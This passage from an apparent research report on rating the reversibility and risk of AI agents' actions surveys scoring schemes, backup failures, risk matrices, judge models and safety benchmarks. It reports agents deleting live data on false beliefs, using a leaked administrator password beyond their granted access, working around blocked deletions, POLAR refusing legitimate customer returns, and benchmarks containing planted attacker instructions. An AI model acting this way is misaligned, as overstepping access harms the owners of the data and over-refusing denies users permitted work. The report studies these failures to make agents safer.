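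score of plan = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …, score of step n)

In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the program blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete undo sequence. It doesn't use a language model, so the same rules and current state always produce the same decision.

Take a simplified cutover plan with three steps. The weights here are invented, but the resulting scores are ones that occurred in the experiments.

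1. The engineers transfer the shop's reserved server capacity to a new host, which charges a fee to transfer it back. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
2. They pause writes. Resuming writes is an exact inverse with a weight of 1, so the score is 1.00.
3. They point the programs at the new database. They can point them back as long as the new database has no orders that the old one lacks. The condition holds and the weight is 0.99, so the score is 0.99.

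The lowest score among the three steps is 0.855, so the program approves the plan. If the engineers add a fourth step that emails every customer, that step scores 0, and so does the whole plan.

The minimum rule stops safe steps from hiding a dangerous one. If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.90, which would pass, but the minimum is 0. But the rule doesn't account for costs that accumulate. A plan with five steps at 0.855 gets the same score as a plan with one, even though undoing it means paying five fees. Multiplying the scores would give 0.46 for the five-step plan, but that is hard to interpret because the scores aren't probabilities. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between ways of undoing an action that has already passed. Someone comparing plans should therefore look at the total cost of undoing each plan as well as its lowest step score.

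The example also shows a problem with the third step. The tested version of POLAR checks its conditions against the current state and doesn't simulate the state after the action. Before the switch, the new database never has extra orders, so the condition holds and the step scores 0.99. Once writes resume, the first order makes the condition false. The score is accurate when the program calculates it but may be wrong a few seconds after the switch, when the engineers would need the rollback.

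Choosing the threshold is mainly a choice about whether to allow compensable actions. The 979 approved plans received only four scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. About a third of the plans received one of the lower two scores, all because of compensable actions. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have excluded all of these plans.

### What POLAR achieved

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings, orders or accounts. They tested six models in three domains (airline, retail and telecom), with 150 attempts per model in each domain. They measured task reward, which reflects whether the agent completed the task as the benchmark required.

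On airline tasks, POLAR raised the average reward of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 0.291 to 0.473. POLAR lowered the average reward of the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B from 0.660 to 0.541 and gpt-oss-120B from 0.527 to 0.453.

On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, and the reward of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR stopped that model from processing a return 150 times and an exchange 103 times, because POLAR's rules treated both as effects outside the system. Customers in these tasks can have good reasons to ask for a return, so the refusals probably explain much of the loss. POLAR improved the reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain.

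It isn't clear that the undo rules were responsible for the gains. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Refusing changes to bookings also prevents wrong ones, which may be enough to raise a weak agent's score. A stronger agent makes fewer wrong changes, so it loses more from refusals.

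Task reward is also a poor measure of prevented harm. If POLAR blocks a disastrous change but the agent then fails the task for another reason, the reward shows no benefit. The reward falls when POLAR blocks a return the customer wanted, even though POLAR may have correctly rated that legitimate action as irreversible. Kang and colleagues recorded 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody independently labelled them as harmful or harmless. To measure prevented harm, researchers would need those labels and a comparison between POLAR and a gate that refuses everything.

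### The share of tools that an agent can undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) covers cases where the user changes the instructions while the agent is working. It divides actions into four classes. Class I actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Class R actions have an exact inverse. Class K actions are compensable, such as booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee. Class X actions are irreversible, such as a payment that has settled.

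When new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done, the action's class determines how hard it is to recover. A class I action leaves nothing to undo, and for class R the agent only has to perform the inverse action. A class K action always requires some compensation. After a conflicting class X action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues stress that a better model can't remove these burdens once the agent has acted. A better model might still choose not to take the action, which is why plans should be rated beforehand.

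They also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of the available tools that are in classes I and R. Suppose an agent has eight tools. Four only read data, two make edits with an exact inverse, one sends emails and one makes payments. The first six are in classes I and R, so the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

The ratio is easy to calculate before the work starts, but it is crude. Adding four more reading tools raises it to 10/12, or about 0.83, without making the payment easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues claim that in a run of n actions, an average of at least (1 − ratio) × n will cause unavoidable losses. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that reads 20 files and sends one email takes far fewer such actions than the formula predicts.

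In Zhai and colleagues' main experiment, agents using DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel and published reports with simulated tools. Partway through, the user contradicted something the agent had just done, for instance by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. Their method goes back to the earliest conflicting action, compensates for it and plans again from there. It threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again from scratch. A separate model rated the quality of the results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

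The ratio predicted quality only roughly. The method scored 3.70 when every tool was in class I or R, then 3.06 at a ratio of 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came once any tools fell outside those classes. At the two lowest ratios, agents that carried on under the new instructions without undoing anything scored about as well as the method.

### The three schemes compared

The schemes put actions in roughly the same order, but they combine steps differently and sometimes disagree about a particular action.

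| | Reversibility Classes (Waghmare and Sufi) | POLAR (Kang and colleagues) | *Revisable by Design* (Zhai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | R0 | No score needed | I |
| Exact restoration | R1 | 1.00 or 0.99 in approved plans | R |
| Compensation at a cost | R2 | 0.855 or 0.81 in approved plans | K |
| Recovery needs outside help or unknown effort | R3 | No separate level | No separate level |
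| No recovery | R4 | 0 | X |
| Combining ratings | Most serious effect of a call | Lowest score of any step | Share of tools in I or R |
| Basis of the rating | Labels drafted with AI | Rules written by a person | Labels on simulated tools |
| Email to a customer | R4 | 0 | K |

The disagreement about email comes from two ideas of what counts as recovery. Zhai and colleagues rate a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it can't make the recipient forget another customer's address. A single label for the email tool must be wrong in one of these cases, and R4 is the safer default because a person can still approve a harmless message.

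The five classes combined with POLAR's minimum rule are probably the most useful way to compare whole plans. R3 separates actions the agent can reverse alone from those it needs someone else to reverse, and the minimum rule prevents many harmless steps from hiding an irreversible one. The reversibility ratio is better for choosing an agent's tools, since every plan made with the same tools has the same ratio.

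### Undo windows and backups

A rating can also be wrong because the undo works only for a limited time or by one route. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer of the cloud host Railway lost a storage volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery window didn't cover deletions made through the programming interface. Yet Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. The customer couldn't reverse the earlier deletion, but it is less clear that Railway couldn't.

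On the five-class scale, the PocketOS deletion turned out to be R3, because recovery was possible with the company's help. But the agent had no reason to expect that help. A plan shouldn't get a better rating because of help that might come but that nobody has promised.

The kind of deletion can matter too. In May 2026, a Railway customer asked for help after accidentally replacing a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). According to the reply, a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped volume does not, and customers have to set up backups themselves. An agent that treats deleting and wiping as the same action would get the rating wrong.

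Backups help only if they survive the action that destroys the data. Crane notes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. The database company ScyllaDB used to delete a cluster's nightly backups whenever a customer deleted the cluster, a group of machines that together run a database. It now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can extend this to 60 days or turn it off. Whether a deletion can be undone may therefore depend on the customer's settings.

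Restoring a backup can itself destroy data. According to Railway's documentation, doing so on Railway removes any newer backups, although Railway keeps the volume that the restored copy replaces. The restored copy also lacks any later changes, so a shop that takes 20 orders a minute and backs up once a day could lose up to 28,800 orders.

Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss by keeping a continuous record of changes, which engineers can use to restore the database to the moment just before a mistake. They can go back only as far as the record does, and the restored database will still be missing any orders that arrived after the mistake.

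### GitLab's untested backups

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost much of its live database. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer was trying to repair the link between the main database and its standby copy, which required an empty data directory on the standby. The engineer started deleting the directory on the main server by mistake and stopped the command after a second or two. By then, only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to the company's first account, published the next day (GitLab, 2017).

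GitLab seemed able to restore the data from the standby copy, a daily backup, daily snapshots or its cloud provider's disk-snapshot service. An agent rating the deletion from this list would probably have called it recoverable. But the engineers had already wiped the standby as part of the repair. The company had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough.

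The daily backup had been failing with an error each time because the backup program was made for version 9.2 of the database software, and GitLab was running version 9.6. The program emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. When the engineers looked for the backups, the storage was empty. Nobody had been responsible for testing whether the company could restore from its backups.

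GitLab recovered because an engineer had happened to make an extra snapshot about six hours before the deletion to get fresh data for a test. Without it, the most recent snapshot would have been almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used slow disks. GitLab estimated that it lost around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. A shop that takes 20 orders a minute would lose 7,200 orders if it restored a six-hour-old snapshot, and it would miss another 21,600 if it stayed closed for 18 hours.

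A plan shouldn't get a good rating just because a backup is documented. The engineers need to have restored one recently and to know how long it took and how old the data was. An agent can ask for the date of the last successful restore even if it can't run one itself. If nobody knows the date, the agent should rate the plan as though the backup didn't exist.

### How a cutover's rating changes

The shop's cutover passes through several of the five classes, and the choice of plan affects when it enters each one. It is R1 until writes resume, because the old database is still complete, the engineers can point the programs back to it, and no customer has acted on the change.

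After the first new order, the engineers can no longer restore the earlier state exactly, because a customer has relied on the new system. If reverse replication is running and the engineers have tested it, the switch becomes R2, since going back requires only a short pause. Without reverse replication it is R3, because someone has to reconcile the two databases first. If the engineers delete the old database and keep no usable copy, the switch becomes R4.

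Two plans can therefore have the same rating at the switch and very different ratings an hour later. A single letter and number for each plan would not show this. The engineers should record when each plan's rating will get worse and why, so that they know how long they have to notice a fault while the plan is still easy to undo.

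## Rating the risk of a plan

A reversibility rating describes how far someone could undo a plan, but not how likely the plan is to fail or how severe a failure would be. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a failure mode, a specific way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the probability of that failure and the severity of its consequences. Expected loss combines probability and severity in one number by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its loss and adding the results.

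### The parts of expected loss

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to delete 10,000 customer accounts that nobody has used for years. There is a 2% chance that the agent's filter is wrong and selects active customers instead. If each lost active account costs the shop $30 and nobody can recover the accounts, then:

expected loss = chance of failure × accounts affected × cost per account = 0.02 × 10,000 × $30 = $6,000

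The agent should report the three parts separately because different precautions change different parts. Testing the filter lowers the chance of failure. Deleting 100 accounts first and checking them lowers the number affected, which reduces the expected loss to $60 as long as the check would reveal a mistake. A backup lowers the cost. If the shop has a 90% chance of restoring everything for $2,000, the average cost of a failure falls from $300,000 to $31,800, and the expected loss falls to $636.

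The probability, here 2%, is usually the least reliable number. If the agent can only narrow the chance to between 0.5% and 5%, it should report an expected loss of $1,500 to $15,000. That range may still be enough to choose between two plans.

### Why a 1-to-5 grid can rank plans wrongly

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead. They rate probability and severity from 1 to 5, then read a priority from a grid or multiply the two ratings. Suppose a probability rating of 2 means 1–5% and 3 means 5–20%. Suppose also that a severity rating of 3 means a cost of $10,000–$100,000 and 4 means $100,000–$1 million.

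The shop's agent could delete the accounts at once or copy them to an archive first. Copying them has a 6% chance of slowing the website and costing the shop $11,000 in sales.

| | Delete at once | Archive first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 2% (rated 2) | 6% (rated 3) |
| Cost of failure | $300,000 (rated 4) | $11,000 (rated 3) |
| Grid score | 8 | 9 |
| Expected loss | $6,000 | $660 |

The grid rates archiving as the riskier plan, although deleting at once has an expected loss nine times as large. Deletion's cost is 27 times as high, but its cost rating is only 4, compared with 3 for archiving. The grid also gives a score of 9 to any plan rated 3 for both probability and cost, whether its expected loss is $500 or $20,000.

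Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that many organisations had adopted risk matrices, partly because official standards encouraged them, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He argued mathematically that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's result that a matrix's ranking agrees with the numerical ranking only under certain conditions. The two can disagree partly because points with the same expected loss lie on a curve on a chart of probability against cost, while a matrix's cells have straight edges. Each cell therefore contains a mixture of larger and smaller risks.

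*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. The problem is worst when the more likely failures are less severe. Plans for a pivotal step often fit this pattern, because a careful plan adds small delays and inconveniences, while a fast one adds a small chance of disaster.

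Risk practitioners have defended the matrix. Talbot (2018) accepts that it can mislead, especially in the hands of inexperienced or biased people, but values it for keeping workshops on track and presenting complicated information simply. In another reply, Talbot thinks the critics' findings are mostly valid within their scope, but that a poorly defined matrix studied without its inputs is a poor guide to real use. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, sides with the critics and suggests that people map out accident scenarios and the controls that would prevent them instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

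Talbot's defence is reasonable for a group of people, but it applies less well to an agent comparing five plans. The agent doesn't need a coloured grid to stay focused, and it can multiply 0.02 by $300,000 as easily as 2 by 4. If its overseers want a simple display, they can sort the plans by expected loss and colour-code the list.

### Rules and the planning model

Fixed rules are the most predictable way to rate a plan, because the same command always gets the same rating. A person can also inspect the rule that produced the rating. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. The undo rules in POLAR, the scoring system that rejects plans containing a step it can't reverse, have the same limit.

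A language model can instead supply the estimates while the decision follows fixed rules. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) does this for a household robot. A model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mention of things that don't exist, and for contradictions with the robot's map. The program adds the scores with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the total is at most 0.30, it carries out the instruction. If the total is above 0.30 but no more than 0.70, it asks the user, and if the total is higher, it refuses.

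Using only the total would miss some serious errors. An instruction to visit an object that almost certainly isn't in the home might score 0.9 for non-existence and 0 for the other two. Its total would be only 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification instead of rejecting it. Sobczak and colleagues add a ceiling for each score and reject any instruction above 0.80 for non-existence, whatever its total. A program that rates database plans could likewise refuse any plan whose backup it can't confirm, whatever its other scores.

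The model that wrote the plan is the easiest one to ask for a risk rating because it already has the context, but it would base the rating on any false beliefs behind the plan, such as the PocketOS agent's assumption about staging.

Even a correct rating may not affect what the model does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When the models were about to act, the probes ranked dangerous actions above safe ones almost perfectly, but the inherited cut-off was in the wrong place. In a Qwen model, the probe's average accuracy on safe and dangerous cases was 50%, no better than guessing. Moving only the cut-off raised it to 97.2%, and the same change in a Mistral model raised it from 52.1% to 92.4%. So the models seem to have had information about the danger when they acted, but not to have used it in the way their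 stated judgments implied. The program that runs the agent therefore has to enforce the rating, because the model may take an action it has just rated unsafe.

### A second model as judge

A model that didn't write the plan can rate it. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses a judge model to rate each proposed action on data exposure, effect on the system, use of credentials, whether it goes beyond the task, and reversibility. The judge then chooses to allow, warn, block or request review, and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It rates reversibility as easy, moderate, hard or impossible. Combining word scales like this one into a single score can cause the same problems as a matrix.

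The judge in AgentTrust receives a description of the action, its parameters and whatever context the program supplies. If that context mislabels a live database as "staging", the judge is unlikely to detect the error. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may also share the planning model's errors if it is built on a similar model.

Some evidence shows how accurate such judges are, but little of it concerns danger. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) asked three models to identify agents' hallucinated actions, meaning actions that didn't fit the agent's situation. All three agreed with human labels on more than 75% of 160 samples. Detecting these actions is useful because a false belief about the system often leads to one, but up to a quarter of the judgments were wrong.

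*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared small judge models with people on 194 written answers. The people rated 15% of the answers as dangerous and the judges rated between 32% and 55%, often because the judges mistook a refusal that discussed a risk for an answer that encouraged it. The two smallest judges also ranked the answering models in a different order than people did, which matters more for comparing plans than a uniform overestimate would. The judges had only 3 to 14 billion parameters and assessed answers, so current frontier models may be much better at judging actions.

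Models can estimate probabilities well when they have relevant statistics. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. Their calibration errors averaged 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, so outcomes they rated at 30% would happen roughly 26–34% of the time. One of their largest errors came when an agent outperformed every agent they had seen. An agent planning a database migration rarely has statistics on similar migrations. If the company has records of its past migrations, it should give them to the model that estimates the chance of failure.

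A judge can also refer uncertain cases to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to find how certain a judge has to be for its error rate to stay below a chosen limit. When the judge is less certain than that, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The error limit is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, so a company with hundreds of labelled file edits but no labelled database deletions can't rely on it for deletions. The paper's judge also assessed whether answers were correct, which is easier to label than whether an action was too dangerous.

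### A reward model trained on human choices

The remaining option is a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two plans they would prefer. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one to compare plans for cleaning up after an agent has already caused harm, for example by posting staff records in a public channel.

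The researchers first used a language model to generate 775 descriptions of harm. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. The researchers turned these explanations into eight criteria, including speed, focus, likelihood of success and avoidance of new harm. Then 230 people rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair, giving 1,150 judgments.

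People tended to choose fast, focused plans and reject comprehensive ones. Whether a plan was likely to succeed or avoid new harm had no consistent effect on their choices. Two people rated each of 150 pairs, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues conclude that there is often no single right answer. The raters may also have disagreed partly because it is hard to predict from a written plan whether it would work.

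In the main test, the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several recovery plans and carried out the highest-ranked one. In one version of the test, GPT-4.1 ranked the plans by comparing them against the eight criteria, and in another, a very small reward model trained on the 1,150 judgments ranked them. People then compared the complete recoveries on 50 tasks in simulated computers.

On a scale like the one for chess ratings, the agent scored 75 points higher with criteria than on its own, and 120 points higher with the reward model. By the formula for that scale, people would prefer the reward model version's recovery to the plain agent's about 67% of the time, and the criteria version's to the plain agent's about 61% of the time. The two versions are 45 points apart, so people would prefer the reward model version's recovery to the criteria version's only about 56% of the time. Li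 and colleagues reported significance tests only against the plain agent.

The result suggests that re-ranking several plans can help, even when a small model does the ranking. But the study concerns plans made after harm, when speed often matters because the damage is continuing. Before an irreversible step, the agent can usually wait. A reward model trained on the choices people made in the study might therefore favour a quick cutover over a careful one. It would also learn which plans people like, which isn't the same as learning which have the lowest expected loss. A company could instead train a model on how its past plans turned out, but few companies have carried out enough irreversible steps to do so.

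### The same mistake on different databases

Any of these raters can misjudge a plan's risk by assuming that a command has the same effect on every system. The database study by Kaya and colleagues measures how much the effect depends on the system, using scripted mistakes in one part and live agents in the other.

In the first part, a script made 22 typical mistakes on four database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included deleting a table, changing every row and running a staging cleanup on live data. Without a backup, almost every mistake that destroyed data on one engine did so permanently on all four. The exception was deleting a table inside a transaction, a group of statements that a user can normally cancel together. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table when the script cancelled the transaction, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent.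 A plan that relies on cancelling the transaction to recover a deleted table would therefore fail on MySQL and MariaDB.

The researchers used the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes to recover the protected data after every mistake. They had made each backup just before the mistakes, with no legitimate changes in between, so the test confirms that the recovery instructions work but not that recovery in real use would lose no data. On MySQL and MariaDB, recovery left behind an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

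Kaya and colleagues also compared two kinds of restriction. A least-privilege account, with only the permissions its work requires, stopped every table deletion and every change to a table's structure. It stopped only a quarter of the mass row deletions and none of the mass updates, because ordinary work needs those permissions. A list of forbidden command patterns stopped half of the mass deletions and all the mass updates, but the researchers had written the list alongside the mistakes it was tested on. Neither restriction stopped the staging cleanup that ran on live data, because both permitted its commands.

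In the second part, agents running small models carried out tasks on nine engines. The tasks contained hazards that the instructions didn't mention, such as a nearly full disk or a backup stored beside the data. The researchers marked some rows as protected. They counted a permanent loss when an agent wrongly deleted or changed any of these rows and the engine's own undo features couldn't restore them. The agents had no prepared backups. The table gives the share of trials with a permanent loss, first counting all protected rows, then excluding those in a backup copy of the orders table.

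| Engine | All protected rows: default account | All protected rows: least privilege | Original rows only: default account | Original rows only: least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
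| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | About 6% | No user accounts |

The agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of the 432 Cassandra trials, but everything could be restored because Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before someone empties or deletes a table. Its 0% rate of permanent loss therefore doesn't show that the agents were more careful there. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, but anyone who noticed the deletion after those eight minutes would have lost the table.

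Least privilege helped most where it blocked the commands that caused the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it mainly protected the backup copy and left the loss of original rows almost unchanged. In the full-disk task, agents that were blocked from emptying or deleting a table sometimes ran the ordinary command for deleting rows on that table instead, in 6 of 36 comparable trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

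An agent can also have more access than its official permissions allow. Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Restricted agents read results containing the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that was part of the task but that their own account couldn't make. A rating based on the account's official permissions would have missed this possibility.

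### How far to trust the database study

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials across the four main models. All four were small enough to run on a laptop, and frontier models might make fewer or different mistakes.

Some of the differences between engines also come from the test set-up. On Valkey, the researchers put the live data in the database that every connection opens first, so a command meant for staging could empty the live database. On MySQL, they cleared a log of changes that might have allowed recovery on a real server. More than half of the losses with default accounts (215 of 392 trials) affected only the backup copy, often because one task told the agent to delete every table that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup.

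Kaya and colleagues registered seven hypotheses before the main experiment, and four did not meet their criteria. One of these four was that the same scripted mistake would often have different permanent effects on different engines, but only 1 of 21 did. The other three hypotheses met their criteria, but two did so largely because of how the researchers had designed the tests, and the third did so only under the original measure of attempted damage. The 432 trials per engine also repeated a small number of tasks, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The researchers develop a database tool, though they disclosed this and published their data.

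These limits make the percentages a poor guide to which engine is safest. The mechanisms are much better established, since they are documented features that anyone can check. The rating has to be based on the actual system's settings, not just the name of its engine. For example, a plan to delete a Cassandra table might deserve a good rating if automatic snapshots are on and a bad one if they have been turned off.

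### What frontier models do

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 106 faults in working PostgreSQL databases. The automated systems correctly diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of 848 runs, fixed it in 19.6% and met the benchmark's standard for a safe repair in 12.4%. If every safe repair also counted as a fix, more than a third of the fixes broke a safety constraint. The best system's safe repair rate was 17.9%, compared with 93.4% for the human database administrator. A company shouldn't assume that a database is safe just because an agent has fixed the fault.

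Real faults may be even harder than benchmark ones. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) points out that benchmarks record all the evidence of a fault, whereas in a live system that evidence may never have been recorded. Without it, even an agent that reasons well may be unable to estimate the chance of failure.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in realistic project folders. Earlier tests such as ToolEmu used a language model to imitate the effects of tools, but SABER runs the commands in an isolated environment and examines what changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest harmful-action rate, at 54.7%. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 63.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%.

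Hu and colleagues excluded from these rates any runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused without good reason. With those runs included, Claude Opus 4.6 acted harmfully in about 47% of its attempts. Every task contained a hazard, and 289 of the 716 contained instructions planted by an attacker. The 186 tasks in which the agent only had to choose a safe way of doing a legitimate job are closer to the accidents with deleted databases. On those, Claude Opus 4.6 acted harmfully in 60.2% of the counted runs and GPT-5.4 in 60.6%. Hu and colleagues counted a run as harmful if either a fixed rule or a judge model flagged it, which catches more harm but can add false alarms.

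The highest average rate, 82.5%, came from tasks in which a file in the project warned that the requested action was unsafe. Agents may pay more attention to direct warnings. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios and found that explicit reminders about authority and safety reduced unsafe behaviour for most kinds of risk. So the program running the agent should probably find the warnings in a project and show them to the agent directly, rather than rely on the agent to act on a comment in a settings file.

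Newer models may do much better. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents in company settings, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both acted safely in 99.1% of suspicious cases. GPT-6 Luna did so in 86.1%, but it was safe in all three runs for only 79.7% of cases, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Because the tasks differ from SABER's, the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't measure progress, but it does mean that a 54.7% rate from an older model is a bad default estimate for a current agent.

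### Facts to verify before giving a number

An unchecked belief can matter more than every other part of the estimate. Suppose an agent plans to delete a table that it believes is in staging. A mistake would cost perhaps $200 if the agent is right, but deleting a live table would cost $500,000. With a 5% chance that the belief is wrong, the expected loss is about $25,000, almost all of it from the chance that the table is live. Checking which database the agent is connected to takes seconds and could remove nearly all of that loss.

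The agent should therefore establish four facts before it rates a plan:

- **Environment.** Ask the server for its name and address, and compare them with the company's record of its live systems. A folder called "staging" isn't evidence.
- **Object.** Identify exactly what the plan will change, count the rows or files, and find out which other programs use them.
- **Permissions.** List what the account can do, including through any other password or token within its reach.
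- **Backup.** Confirm where the backup is, that the plan can't delete it too, and when someone last restored from it.

The first two facts determine how much a failure would affect and how serious the loss would be. Permissions limit how far the damage could spread if the agent departs from the plan, and the backup determines how much of the loss someone could recover. The agent should get each fact from the system itself where it can, and record it beside the rating so that an overseer can check it. If it can't establish one of the facts, it should calculate the expected loss for both the most likely value and the worst plausible one.

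In the shop's cutover, this means confirming that the agent is connected to the live databases rather than the rehearsal copy, and that it has counted the orders in both. The agent also has to find out whether its account can delete the old database and whether anyone has restored the shop's latest backup. It has to check again shortly before the switch, because an engineer may have changed a permission or turned off a backup since it wrote the plan.

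## Testing plans before execution by simulation, dry run or copy

An agent needs lookahead, which means predicting or testing a plan's effects before carrying it out. Checking that a database is live and has a backup only establishes what the plan would act on. Lookahead methods range from asking a language model to predict the result to running the whole plan on a writable copy of the database. Methods closer to the real system usually reveal more, but they take longer to set up, and a careless test can itself do damage.

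| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model imagines the outcome | Obvious consequences and forgotten steps | Anything the model wrongly believes about the system |
| A trained world model predicts the outcome | The usual response of a familiar system | Rare events and details missing from its training data |
| A dry run lists the intended changes | Which objects a tool would create, change or delete | Errors and side effects that appear only during execution |
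| The database runs a transaction and cancels it | The rows that really change and the rules they break | Effects outside the database |
| The agent runs the plan on a database branch | Errors and results of the whole plan | Live load, real outside services and later changes to the live data |

None of these methods can recall a message that the test itself has sent.

### Imagined outcomes

A world model is a model or program that predicts the next state of an environment after a given action. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model prompted to predict what would happen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models and describes a common pattern in which the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks one. WebDreamer, an early system from 2024, did this for clicks on websites without extra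 training.

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead these predictions stay accurate. They gave three models a web page and an action and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models chose correctly in 77% to 86% of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%. The models did worse at writing out a whole procedure for a task on a website or desktop computer, with only 50% to 65% of their procedures matching the instructions for the actual software. The others tended to contain plausible steps that the software didn't allow, or steps in the wrong order.

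R-WoM addresses this by finding tutorials for the software and giving them to the world model. With tutorials, 85% to 95% of the procedures matched, although some of that rise is expected because the judge also compared the procedures with tutorials. The tutorials also made longer predictions more useful. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving after two steps of lookahead and then declined, while R-WoM's improved up to about three.

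On a set of desktop tasks, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% without lookahead, 31.2% with WebDreamer and 38.5% with R-WoM. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained less. On tasks without ready-made tutorials, its completion rate rose from 45.8% to 49.3% when R-WoM supplied instructions written from recordings of other tasks.

A company can apply the same idea by giving the model documentation for its own systems. General knowledge of cloud hosting would probably not have revealed that Railway, PocketOS's host, delayed only some volume deletions. Even good documentation may leave out how one program affects another. Li and colleagues cite work in which language models often failed to predict cascading side effects in company systems whose state was partly hidden. For example, deleting a customer's record might cause a separate billing program to cancel that customer's subscription.

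### Training a world model

Developers can also train a model to predict what happens next, using records of states, actions and results. The usual training rewards predictions whose text resembles the real result. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

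Researchers compared pages that lacked the product the agent needed with pages that lacked only irrelevant products. A measure of word overlap gave the pages without the needed product 0.96 out of 1 and the usable pages 0.80. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred the pages without the needed product. Similarly, a prediction about a database could describe 40 tables correctly and omit the one that the plan would empty.

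Huang and colleagues therefore reward a prediction for preserving the agent's next decision. A separate, fixed model receives the real state and calculates how likely it would be to take the action that came next in the records. It then does the same with the predicted state. The reward compares the two average log-probabilities per token:

reward = −|log-probability given the predicted state − log-probability given the real state|

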